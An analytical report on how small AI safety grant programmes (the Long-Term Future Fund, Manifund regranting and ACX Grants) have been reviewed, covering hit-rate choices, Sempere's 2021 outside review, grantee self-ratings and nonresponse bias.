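# Published reviews of how small AI safety grants turned out

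## What small AI safety funders pay for, and what a review of their grants must establish

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and public education that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Donations pay for much of it, and most of the donated money comes in large grants. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is the field's biggest funder. It gave about $409 million in 232 grants in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The average grant was close to $1.8 million.

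Small funders give between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars, often to one person or to an organisation that barely exists yet. A few of these funders, and a few outsiders, have published reviews of how the grants turned out. Three programmes matter here because people have publicly reviewed their grants: the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund's regranting programme and ACX Grants.

### The three programmes

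The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran from 2017 until August 2026 as a donor-supported fund within EA Funds, which belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, so the average grant was a little over $40,000. The fund's outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the people who chose the grants worked part-time because the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week on the kind of work it was paying for, such as technical research or running an organisation.

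The fund's scale varied widely. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report 327 grants totaling $12.16 million over sixteen months, with 37% of applications accepted. For the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report 141 grants totaling $5.36 million, with 19% accepted. By 2025 the fund was down to 20 grants and about $1.2 million. A success rate from one of these periods may not apply to another, because the fund selected differently when it accepted 19% of applications than when it accepted 37%.

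Outside reviewers of the LTFF also have to start from an incomplete public list of its grants. Manifund found 700 grants in the fund's database but 823 in its payout figures, a gap of about 123 grants and $4.9 million. Some are missing because grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly, as 52 did in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover.

EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. The old managers did not want to hand over the LTFF name. The LTFF's lead writes that its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, several of whom now give money through other channels. A review of old LTFF grants is therefore evidence about those people, but only weak evidence about the new fund.

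Manifund is a US charity that has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023. In regranting, individuals called regrantors each get a budget and make grants from it on their own judgement, with no committee. According to Manifund (2025), budgets start at $100,000, grants are typically $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can reach the grantee in under a week. Most regrantors have day jobs in the field. The 2025 group included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. By mid-2026 the programme had paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

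Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants with help from volunteer experts in choosing grants. For the 2025 round, he contributed $200,000 of his own money and expected other donors to bring the total to about $1 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025). The round drew 654 applications and funded 42, and the projects listed in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) range from screwworm control to kidney donation. AI safety is a small part of the list: $65,000 for an Australian policy organisation, $30,000 for explaining AI scenarios to EU policymakers, $15,000 for research on whether language models can report how they reach decisions, and $5,000 of computing time to generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. AI safety donors could therefore learn little from an overall success rate for ACX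 Grants.

Other programmes have since begun making similar grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, made roughly 1,250 small grants between January and the start of November 2026, more than the LTFF made in nine years.

### What the money buys

Manifund's list is the best place to see what small grants buy, because it shows the amount of each one. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, has 146 grants worth about $2.0 million. Some are stipends, such as $32,000 for three months of moving into AI safety research. Some keep new organisations running, such as Lyptus Research in Sydney, which got $150,000 in two payments. Others fund specific studies, such as $41,000 for work on how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. A fair share goes to media, including $100,000 for a feature film about humans gradually losing power to machines. The smallest grants cover travel, such as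 $600 to present a poster in Tokyo.

The listed grant amounts were very uneven. Seventy-two of the 146 grants were for about $5,000 or less and made up about 9% of the money, while the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 43%. Five grants went to the research organisation Forethought, which received $365,000 from five regrantors. If Forethought does well, a reviewer who counts grants will count that success five times.

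### Four questions about one grant

Whether a grant worked is four separate questions, which reviews often treat as one. Suppose a fund gives a software engineer $30,000 to spend six months learning AI safety research. This is an upskilling grant, a stipend that lets someone study or try out the work. She promises to finish a course of reading and to repeat a published experiment on the inner workings of a language model.

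The easiest question to answer is whether the grantee did the work. She states in her final report that she read the material and ran the experiment, and anyone can check if she posted her code. Without the code, the reviewer has only a self-report, an outcome that the grantee states and nobody else has checked.

To judge whether the work was good, somebody competent has to read it. If an expert finds a grantee's experiment careful but unoriginal, that would be a disappointing result for a research grant. It may be fine for an upskilling grant, since the point was to train a researcher, and what she can do afterwards is better evidence. Even a finished product can leave a grant's value uncertain. One ACX grant paid for a survey of attitudes to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and it led to a paper in a scientific journal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*,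 Alexander calls the paper great and assumes that it will change some minds, but he finds it frustrating that the effects are hard to measure.

A review must establish whether the grant caused the outcome. If a grantee has a job at an AI safety organisation a year later, she might have reached the same job without the grant, through savings, another funder or a training programme. What would have happened without the grant is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If the grant got her into the field six months sooner, it added six months of her work, rather than her whole career. Funders worry about this. When Manifund chose its regrantors for 2025, it mostly avoided people who were already grantmakers, reasoning that they might have found money for the same projects elsewhere. It has been more open to them for 2026.

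Whether the decision was sound depends on what the fund knew at the time. Suppose the fund thought that a grant like this had a one-in-five chance of adding a researcher to the field who would not otherwise have entered it, and that it valued such a researcher at $250,000. The grant's expected value is then $50,000 and its cost is $30,000, so the fund should make it, while expecting such grants to fail four times out of five. If the grantee goes back to her old job, that doesn't by itself show that the fund made a mistake, nor would her becoming an outstanding researcher show that it used good judgement, because it may have approved her application for bad reasons and got lucky.

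To judge a funding decision, a reviewer needs the application, the references and the fund's reasoning at the time. Outsiders rarely have all of these. The fund does, but it would be judging its own work. When the aim is to decide who gets the next budget, the quality of past decisions is also the most important thing to establish. Manifund writes in *Who we'd like as regrantors* that it wants people who made good calls in the past to have more money to give now, and that it hopes to offer its chosen regrantors $50,000 each. If past calls looked good mainly by luck, or because the grantees would have succeeded anyway, this approach rewards the wrong people.

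### How a hit rate moves

The hit rate is the share of reviewed grants that the reviewer judges successful. It depends a good deal on the reviewer's choices, as well as on the funder. For example, a reviewer might assess ten hypothetical grants worth $300,000 in total.

| Grant | Amount | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up money for an organisation | $100,000 | Still running, well regarded |
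| Research project | $50,000 | A paper that others build on |
| Research project | $40,000 | A paper that nobody uses |
| Upskilling | $30,000 | Finished, now works in AI safety |
| Upskilling | $20,000 | Finished, went back to old job |
| Video series | $20,000 | Made, few viewers |
| Research project | $15,000 | Abandoned |
| Upskilling | $10,000 | No information |
| Workshop | $10,000 | No information |
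| Conference travel | $5,000 | No information |

A lenient reviewer asks only whether the grantee did the work, and six of the ten grants pass. A stricter reviewer also requires a clearly valuable result, so only the organisation, the first paper and the person who now works in the field pass. The strictest reviewer also asks whether the grant made the difference. If the organisation had other backers and the new researcher had another offer, only the first paper would pass.

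| Bar for success | By grants, unknowns as failures | By grants, unknowns left out | By dollars, unknowns as failures | By dollars, unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee did the work | 60% | 86% | 87% | 95% |
| Clearly valuable result | 30% | 43% | 60% | 65% |
| Valuable, and due to the grant | 10% | 14% | 17% | 18% |

So the same ten grants can have a hit rate anywhere from 10% to 95%. The bar for success matters most, but the other choices also make a sizeable difference. Counting by dollars raises the middle figure from 30% to 60%, mostly because of one $100,000 grant to an organisation. If that organisation had folded, the dollar rate would have been 27%.

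A careful review gives two success rates, one that counts grantees who never replied as failures and one that leaves them out. Counting them as failures understates success, because Alexander reports that many of his requests for updates landed in spam folders and that one grantee who never replied had apparently started a PhD. Leaving them out probably overstates success, because people with good news have more reason to write back.

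Some outcomes won't fit the categories. An ACX grant supported a ballot proposal for a new voting method in Seattle. The proposal lost, but a rival reform that the city council had put up to compete with it passed. Alexander asks whether that counts as a success but doesn't answer. Another grantee found his research harder than he had expected and returned the money. That grant hardly failed in the usual sense, even though the project did.

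### Why a low hit rate is hard to read

Many small funders say they expect most of their grants to fail. Hits-based giving means accepting many failures in the expectation that a few large successes will outweigh them. EA Funds says that most grants from its new fund will return little or nothing, and that the occasional "home run" will make up for the rest.

If that is right, a hit rate leaves out what matters most, the size of the hits. Two funds might each spend $3 million on 100 grants of $30,000 and have ten successes, a hit rate of 10%. If every success in the first fund is worth $100,000, its grants produce $1 million of value. If nine of the second fund's successes are worth $100,000 each and the tenth is worth $20 million, its grants produce about seven times what it spent. A very high hit rate could even be a bad sign for this type of funder, since it may mean that the fund only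 backs low-risk projects that someone else would have paid for.

*Regranting in 2026* (Manifund, 2026) argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. That can be true, but a list of successes isn't enough to show it. The successes have to be worth more than everything the programme spent, counting only the part of their value that the grants caused. The failures also have to do no harm beyond the loss of the money spent on them, which a list of successes can't show. Sometimes they do more harm than that. The LTFF's outgoing lead says that some of the grants he was most excited about created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism out of proportion to their size.

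A review can't hold a funder to account if the funder can attribute a low hit rate to bold bets and a high one to skill. The funder can prevent this by saying beforehand roughly how many grants it expects to succeed and how large the successes should be.

### Kinds of review

The published reviews differ mainly in who judges and what that person can see. Some cover single grants, while others cover the funder as a whole. For example, Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes how the charity, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations.

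| Kind of review | Who judges | From what information | How long after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of public records | An outsider | Papers, posts, websites, public profiles | About two to three years |
| Survey of grantees | The grantees, with comments from the funder | Short self-reports | About one year and three years |
| Career tracing | The funder or an outsider | The jobs that grantees now hold | Varies |
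| Account of selected grants | The funder | Grantees' reports, public results, personal knowledge | Mostly two to three years |
| Valuation by later fundraising | The funder | Money that the grantee went on to raise | About three years |
| Internal review | The fund's managers | Applications, private notes, follow-up | Varies |
| Outside check on a fund | A charity evaluator | The fund's grantmaking as a whole | No fixed interval |

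## An outsider's search of public records: the LTFF's 2018 and 2019 grants

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher who did not work for the fund, published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which looked at what had become of two early rounds of LTFF grants. He relied almost entirely on what he could find online, because contacting people would have taken much more work and he was curious how far a reviewer could get without it. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

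He picked the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. The fund's earliest grants had gone mostly to established organisations, with little explanation. A new team led by Oliver Habryka then started making more grants, took more risks and published its reasons. By mid-2021 the people funded in these two rounds had had at least two years to produce something.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report lists five grants worth $95,500, which the fund chose quickly to finish before the end-of-year giving season. Its *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150, plus two worth a total of $48,000 that the fund's managers recommended but private donors paid for. Sempere's review covers 28 grants, which matches the two lists only if he included the two privately funded grants, and even then his dollar total is $20,000 lower than the fund's. Including them makes sense in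 a test of the managers' judgement.

By a rough count, 16 of the 26 grants the fund paid for were about AI safety. Others went to a biosecurity summit, a forecasting website and research on the psychology of altruism. Sempere doesn't break down his results by topic, so readers can't calculate a success rate for AI safety grants from his table.

### Method and results

For each grantee, Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site where AI safety researchers often post their work, and the EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He kept the searches short, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He followed up on some of the grants where he found little, then put each grant in one of five categories.

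| Sempere's rating | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All rated or searched | $803,650 | | 23 | |

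The table leaves out five more grants, worth $195,000, where Sempere thought people might see a conflict of interest. He also declined to judge grants when people had told him about them privately without knowing he might one day evaluate them.

### The two verdicts he published

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, got $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. (Two years of grants, or $78,000, divided by 963,000 views is about 8 cents.) Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund can't take all the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap and rated the grant more successful than expected.

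The view counts are good evidence that Miles did the work and that people watched it, but much weaker evidence of what the grant added, because he was already making videos and his audience might have grown anyway. Sempere says the value of the videos probably depends on whether they produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which he found hard to measure. So a grant could get his top rating for reaching a large audience before anyone knew whether it had any of these effects.

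The second verdict is on Kocherga, a venue in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, written before the grant, describes Kocherga as hosting 40 to 50 events a month and close to making a profit, but needing money to stay open. The LTFF gave it $50,000. In 2021 the organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga alive until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online, with 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere warned that the project was hard to evaluate for someone who doesn't speak Russian. He thought the case for it was about as good as three years earlier, and rated it as successful as expected.

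The evidence that the LTFF's money made a difference is stronger for Kocherga than for the videos. Before the grant, Kocherga's organiser, Vyacheslav Matyukhin, wrote in a comment that he had recently applied to two other effective altruism funders. One turned him down and asked him to reapply, and the other referred him back to the first. These were the obvious alternatives to the LTFF, though he might still have kept the venue open with small donations.

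In a later comment, Matyukhin writes that the physical venue closed during the pandemic and that the project has been mostly dead since he left the country after the start of the war in Ukraine. It has now shut down its last online chats too. A reviewer who ran the same search today would probably rate Kocherga lower than Sempere did, so a rating depends on the year of the search. A lower rating wouldn't make the 2019 decision a bad one, since the fund could hardly have planned for a pandemic and a war, and the venue's events may have done good while it was open.

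### Recomputing the hit rate

Sempere describes the outcome as a 30 to 40% success rate but doesn't show how he calculated it. If success means doing as well as expected or better, 11 of the 23 grants in his table (48%) succeeded. Those grants received about 41% of the money.

At least two calculations give results in his range. Counting the five grants he left out as failures gives 39% by number of grants and 33% by dollars. Alternatively, of the 17 grants he could rate, 35% beat expectations. A reader can't tell which of these he meant, if either, and they are very different claims about the fund.

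| What counts | By grants | By dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected only, unknowns as failures | 26% | 22% |
| As expected or better, unknowns as failures | 48% | 41% |
| As expected or better, unknowns left out | 65% | 63% |
| As expected or better, unknowns as successes | 74% | 76% |
| All 28 grants, unknown and left-out grants as failures | 39% | 33% |
| All 28 grants, unknown and left-out grants as successes | 79% | 81% |

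The share of grants that did as well as expected could be anywhere from 39% to 79% without changing any of Sempere's verdicts, so both supporters and critics of the fund could quote this table honestly.

The dollar figures are even less reliable, because one grant affects them so much. The largest grant in the two rounds was $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. That is more than the total for any of the four categories Sempere rated, so the CFAR grant must be either among the grants with very little information or missing from the table. If it's in the table, it makes up more than half the money in its row, and counting it as a success would raise the success rate by dollars from 41% to 59%.

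Luck also affects the success rate. If these 23 grants are a random sample of those the same managers would make in similar conditions, 11 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 67%. A team whose grants succeed a third of the time could easily have produced this result, and so could a team whose grants succeed 60% of the time. That interval counts all six grants with unknown outcomes as failures. If all six had succeeded, the upper end would be about 87%.

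Commenters on the review also pointed out that the LTFF of 2021 was quite different from the fund that made these grants, and the fund's own reports support this. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report announces two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, whom the fund recruited for their backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Bergal was chairing the fund by then, and the managers expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. A donor who read Sempere's review in June 2021 was therefore deciding whether to give to a larger fund with a different chair.

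### Better than whose expectation?

Two of the five categories compare a grant's results with what was expected. Nobody had recorded a forecast for each grant in 2018 or 2019, so Sempere had to judge what it would have been reasonable to expect in 2021, when he already knew a good deal about the results. People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. A reviewer with this tendency would rate some surprising successes as merely expected and judge some failures too harshly.

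When a commenter asked whose expectation he meant, Sempere replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This standard is sensible and more concrete than the category names suggest, but it depends on the quality of the rationales, which varied a lot. Some of the April 2019 write-ups run to several paragraphs and include the manager's doubts. One $40,000 grant got two sentences, which said that the money would pay for a research assistant and other expenses and that people the fund trusted had recommended the grant.

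A long rationale can also be hard to use when judging how a grant turned out. Habryka recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that he thought this line of research was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems. He supported the grant because he admired how the student went about the work, and because researchers he trusted were more excited about the topic than he was. If the student published good papers on side effects, the student might reasonably call that better than expected, but Habryka might care more about whether other people had copied the student's approach.

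Failure is often the expected outcome of a risky grant, but Sempere evidently didn't use "expected" in that sense, because he put failures in separate categories. The standard changes down his table, though, from what he expected to what he hoped for, and then to plain success or failure.

One commenter suggested reading the table as a test of calibration, meaning how well expectations match results on average. Among the 17 grants that Sempere could rate, six did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse, which is the pattern you would expect if expectations were about right. But a fund could produce the same split with low expectations and mediocre grants, or with high expectations and excellent ones. The 48% is therefore comparable with another funder's hit rate only if the same reviewer applied the same standard to both.

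The table also doesn't show how large any success was. Someone else noted that one grant could have produced 99% of all the value, and that this grant could even be in the category for disappointing results. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories, and said that ignoring total value was one of his least favorite parts of the review. He found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but allowed that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. At least one reader, by contrast, thought at first that so many good results meant the LTFF wasn't taking enough risk.

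### When a search finds nothing

Six grants, with more than a third of the money, left so little trace online that Sempere couldn't rate them. His first instinct was to assume they had failed. When he followed up on some, he found grantees who hadn't published their work, had put it somewhere hard to find, or had done something that doesn't leave a clear product. He doesn't say how many such grantees he found.

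Because not all of the unknown grants turned out to be failures, a reviewer can't safely assume that a grant failed when a search finds nothing. The project may have been abandoned, but it may also have produced a private report or a successful workshop that nobody wrote about. Finding nothing is probably still a slightly bad sign, but how bad depends on what the grant was for. A video maker with nothing online after two years has almost certainly not made any videos, while a researcher who advises an organisation in private could be doing very well.

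The Long-Term Future Fund arranged for some grants to be evaluated in ways outsiders wouldn't see. Three of the April 2019 grants, for $30,000 each, paid for independent research on basic concepts in AI safety. The fund said that researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would assess its quality. Their assessment would be much better evidence than a count of blog posts, but a Google search will find it only if someone posts it.

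Sempere's most useful finding is that grantees with experience in the work they proposed seem to have done significantly better, though missing information can also distort this kind of comparison. He suggests a model in which people start something for free, show that they can do it and get paid for it later, but notes that this has tradeoffs. The most obvious is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

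The finding is plausible, and a commenter who had read the private version of the review had much the same impression. But Sempere gives no numbers for it, and his method would tend to produce this pattern even if experience made no difference. Experienced people are more likely to have a website, a following and the habit of publishing, so a brief search is more likely to find their successes. They're also more likely to have other funding, as Miles did, so a grant to them may add less.

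Sempere added a few more patterns at readers' request. Individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations. Grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what they promised. Most researchers did visibly well, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he acknowledged that he might be calling those plans vague because they hadn't worked out. He counted only one upskilling grant, so his review provides almost no evidence about that type of grant, and later checks of grantees' careers are a better source.

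### How independent was the review?

Sempere didn't choose which grants to review, which is an advantage over a fund that writes up its own. He wasn't entirely independent of the fund, though. The idea for the review came from Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools. Gooen had received $20,000 from the fund in November 2018 and $70,000 in April 2019, together about 9% of what it paid out in the two rounds under review.

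Sempere had also received an LTFF grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report lists $41,337 for him to spend a year on independent research, part of it on forecasting with Gooen at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. The payout date was seven months before he published the review, so he was probably living on the fund's money while he evaluated its grants. Matt Wage, the fund manager who wrote up Sempere's grant, had also written up four of the April 2019 grants.

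Sempere says in the review that he skipped five grants over possible conflicts of interest. He doesn't name them, although Gooen's two are obvious candidates, and he doesn't mention his own grant. The fund had published that grant, so he wasn't hiding anything, but many readers wouldn't have known to look for it.

None of this proves that he went easy on the fund. He rated six of the 17 grants below what he had expected or hoped for and called the overall result disappointing, which someone writing to please a funder wouldn't do. But readers have to take his fairness on trust. The categories are a matter of judgement, and an evaluator who might apply to the same fund again has a reason to resolve close calls in its favour, perhaps without noticing. If he was a little too kind in three cases, the hit rate should have been 35% instead of 48%.

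### Why most of the verdicts are private

Readers could settle much of this by checking the individual verdicts, but Sempere published only two of the 23. His full version covers the public evidence on each grant and the reasons for his rating. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

Sempere (2021), in *Measure is unceasing*, describes five options he considered. He could publish everything, everything except the most embarrassing verdicts, only the positive verdicts, only the totals, or two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one about somebody who had agreed to it. He chose the two examples because that seemed the least risky.

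His main concern was for grantees who had produced nothing. They might already feel bad, and a public verdict could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had tried something risky in good faith, and that it would be wrong to punish them for failing. He also knew his ratings were speculative. A few mistakes may roughly cancel out across 23 grants, but wrongly labeling someone a failure still harms that person, possibly in their next job application.

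This argument is strong for individuals, especially after such a brief search, but much weaker for organisations. Sempere himself says that positive and negative evaluations of organisations and public figures seem to be fair game. The two rounds included grants to MIRI, CFAR and Ought, a nonprofit trying to put ideas from AI safety research into practice. He could have published his evaluations of those grants and still protected every private person on the list.

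The argument for openness is that readers would learn more about the fund and could correct any mistakes the reviewer made. Both published examples are successes, so readers have never seen what he counted as a failure, and one reader complained that this made the success rate hard to interpret. Grantees with unpublished work also can't point it out to him unless they know he found nothing.

Sempere considered letting people respond before publication, which would help with this problem, but he worried about the extra work. Asking for permission takes less work, and at least one person funded in 2019 volunteered in the comments to have their evaluation made public. But people with good results are more likely to agree. There's also a case for publishing all the evaluations at once or none, since a harsh evaluation published alone draws more attention to its subject than it would in a list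 of twenty.

The Long-Term Future Fund had faced the same tension in late 2020, the year before Sempere's review, when it received feedback that its detailed public reports might put people off applying. It responded by making its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student in technical AI safety. The managers acknowledged that anonymity makes it harder for donors to hold them to account, so they asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no ties to the fund, to check the decision. He thought the grant was clearly good enough to fund. An outsider can't search for the results of such a grant, because the recipient isn't named.

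## Asking the grantees: the ACX Grants updates of 2022 and 2025

Most ACX Grants have nothing to do with AI safety. The programme is still useful to AI safety funders because Scott Alexander asked the grantees how their projects had gone, which Sempere had decided was too much work. Alexander asked the first cohort after about one year and again after about three, and he published the answers for each project, including the disappointing ones.

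The two cohorts contain 73 grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* lists 38 from late 2021, worth about $1.65 million, for projects ranging from a deworming drug to lawsuits against chicken farms. Anonymous outside donors funded two more. *ACX Grants Results 2024* lists another 33, worth about $1.31 million. On a generous count, nine of the 73 involve AI safety, including two whose grantees moved into the field only later.

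Alexander deliberately funded few AI safety projects. In 2021 the LTFF offered to judge all AI-related applications, and he passed them on without considering them further. His surveys don't cover what happened to those projects. In 2024 he had a rule against funding AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), broke it twice, and then promised to stick to it. The AI safety grants in the surveys are therefore exceptions made by a funder who was trying to avoid them, and a fund that looked for such projects would have chosen differently.

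### Scores after one year

In late 2022 Alexander asked the first cohort for a progress report and a score from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten published 33 of the scores. The other seven projects have a question mark instead, in some cases because the grantees wanted to keep their progress private.

| Self-rating | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
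| Projects | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Grantees reported that 24 projects were ahead of expectations, four were on track and five were behind. The published scores average 6.7. Alexander's average of 6.5 includes some projects he kept private, so those must have scored lower on average.

If each project had been as likely to beat expectations as to fall short, a split of 24 to 5 or better would come up less than once in 3,000 tries, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. Sempere's outside ratings of LTFF grants, by contrast, split evenly between better and worse than expected. The grants and reviewers were different, but the gap is in the direction one would expect when people grade their own work.

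Alexander suggests three explanations. The grantees may have underestimated their chances when they applied, they may have exaggerated their progress to look good, or things may really have gone better than expected.

Modest forecasts seem the least likely of these. People applying for $50,000 have a strong reason to make their project sound promising, and these grantees had beaten about 600 other applicants. They may have privately expected less, but Alexander published no forecasts to compare the scores with, so each grantee had to judge how the project was going and remember what they had expected a year earlier.

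Inflation is more plausible. The grantees were writing to the person who had paid them, who might pay them again, and who was going to publish their answers on a widely read blog. Fourteen of the 40 used the update to ask readers for something, most often money or staff. Those 14 gave themselves 6.9 on average, against 6.5 for the other 19 with published scores, a gap too small to prove anything. Some grantees were plainly candid, including a researcher who gave himself 1 out of 10 because he hadn't started. But a little generosity from everyone would be enough to produce most of the effect. If every grantee had added one point, 18 of the honest scores would have been ahead, six on track and nine behind.

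There is also decent evidence that the grantees were lucky. Just after the first grants, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving large sums to similar projects. Of the three projects that scored 10, two received new grants from FTX and the third, the deworming group, received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Alexander thought the programme's most important result might have been drawing bigger funders' attention to his grantees, since this brought in more money than his own grants.

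That may be right, but the bigger funders might have found the same projects without him. A grantee who has just raised a lot of money will also feel that things are going well, whether or not the research is any closer to working. The luck ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

Alexander wasn't sure he had learned anything from the answers. Most of the projects were slow and had nothing decisive to report after a year, so a high score often meant only that the grantee had hired someone, gotten an approval or run the first simulations.

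### What became of the high and low scores

In 2025 he wrote to the first cohort again and to the second cohort for the first time. He published no scores this time, so readers can't track how the average changed. They can still compare what a grantee claimed in 2022 with what had happened by 2025.

| Project | Grant | Score in 2022 | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software to check the design of drug trials | $100,000 | 10 | Wrote the software and a paper, then moved to AI safety |
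| Deworming drug | $150,000 | 10 | Three mid-stage trials under way in Peru |
| Search engine for forecasts | $10,000 | 8 | Online, with occasional maintenance |
| Economic advice to poor countries | $75,000 | 6 | Reports contributing to 2,000 jobs in Rwanda |
| Open-source vaccines | $100,000 | 6 | No reply; Alexander thinks it mostly fizzled out |
| Wiki on forecasting | $5,000 | 4 | No reply; online but not very active |
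| Research on how the brain represents precision | $40,000 | 1 | Returned the money |

The highest and lowest scores seem to have had some relation to how the projects turned out. Five grantees had rated themselves 4 or less. One returned the grant, and two didn't reply in 2025. The fourth, a campaign for carbon taxes in Utah, had failed to collect enough signatures to get on the 2024 ballot. The fifth, a service that matches scientists with collaborators, described how it works but gave no results. None of the five projects rated 9 or 10 had obviously collapsed, though one asked to keep its details private. Another works on making egg cells from ordinary cells, and Alexander couldn't judge its progress because the only evaluator he trusted on the subject had started a competing company.

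Scores in the middle of the scale predicted almost nothing about how projects turned out. Six grantees rated their projects 6. One of these projects now advises governments in three African countries and two Indian states, and another has tried to replicate eleven psychology papers and succeeded with nine. The six also include the vaccine group and a journal for unconventional science that closed in 2025. A funder using the 2022 scores to decide whom to support again could have identified most of the stalled projects, but couldn't have told which of the rest would succeed.

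The 2025 answers also included setbacks that someone trying to impress a funder would mostly have left out. Sempere had scored his forecast search engine 8 in 2022. In 2025 he reported that its new dashboards hadn't taken off, that keeping it running had been costly and that a rival service might now be the better choice.

### The people who didn't answer

No entry in the 2022 post mentions a missing reply. In 2025, 13 of the 40 first-cohort grantees (33%) and four of the 33 in the second cohort (12%) didn't send an update. Another four kept their progress wholly or partly private. Waiting three years to survey grantees gives projects time to succeed or fail, but by then a third of the grantees may have changed jobs, changed email address or lost interest.

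The silent grantees had already been doing slightly worse in 2022. Eleven of the 13 have published scores from that year, which average 6.1, compared with 7.0 for everyone else. With so few projects, the difference could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

Alexander found more recent information on eight of the 13, mostly on websites, newsletters and LinkedIn. A laboratory developing a gel to repair the brain after strokes had a long list of publications that he couldn't interpret, so he had OpenAI's o3 model summarise them and concluded that progress was about average for the field. A team screening psychiatric drugs had told him the year before that it had made something exciting and would start a company, but he couldn't find the company. In the second cohort, he found websites for two of the four silent grantees and nothing for the other two, whose grants were $1,000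 and $1,500.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one of the grantees who hadn't replied wrote that he didn't think he had ever received the email. Another reader explained that the grantee at ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, had left the organisation, and that the project had led to a peer-reviewed paper. So at least one of the 13 projects without a reply had produced finished work. Publishing results by project lets readers fill in such gaps, an advantage Sempere gave up when he kept most of his verdicts private.

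Even if every grantee had replied, the surveys would cover only grants Alexander picked himself. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*, the applicants he didn't fund could enter an impact market, where investors back a project hoping that a later funder will pay for its results. When a reader asked how the market was going, Alexander replied that he was evaluating only the grants he had assigned. Another reader proposed asking rejected applicants how far they had got without the money, which he hasn't done in either survey.

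### The AI safety grants

| Grant | Amount | State in 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview costs for a would-be professor | $5,000 | Leads AI safety research at a university | Alexander's word; grantee anonymous |
| A year of an Australian political operative's time | $90,000 | Led to the policy group Good Ancestors | The group exists and publishes its work |
| Good Ancestors | $65,000 | Lobbies on AI safety, gave evidence to the Senate | Parliamentary record; influence is self-reported |
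| Drug-trial software | $100,000 | Team moved to AI safety research | Published papers |
| A political career | $10,000 | Lost the election, works at an AI policy think tank | Alexander's word; grantee anonymous |
| Luca De Leo, to get started in AI safety research | Not published | Runs a university AI safety group in Buenos Aires | Alexander's search; easy to check |
| Tarbell, for journalists who cover AI | $32,000 | Fellowship running | Public website |
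| Workshop on "conceptual boundaries" in AI safety | $40,000 | Workshop took place | Public write-up |
| Apart Research, which helps people into AI safety research | $59,000 | Running, short of money | Its own published figures |

None of the nine looks like a failure, but reporting a hit rate of 100% would be a mistake. Three grantees didn't reply, two are anonymous, and for most of the others the public evidence shows that they did something, but not that it mattered or that the grant caused it.

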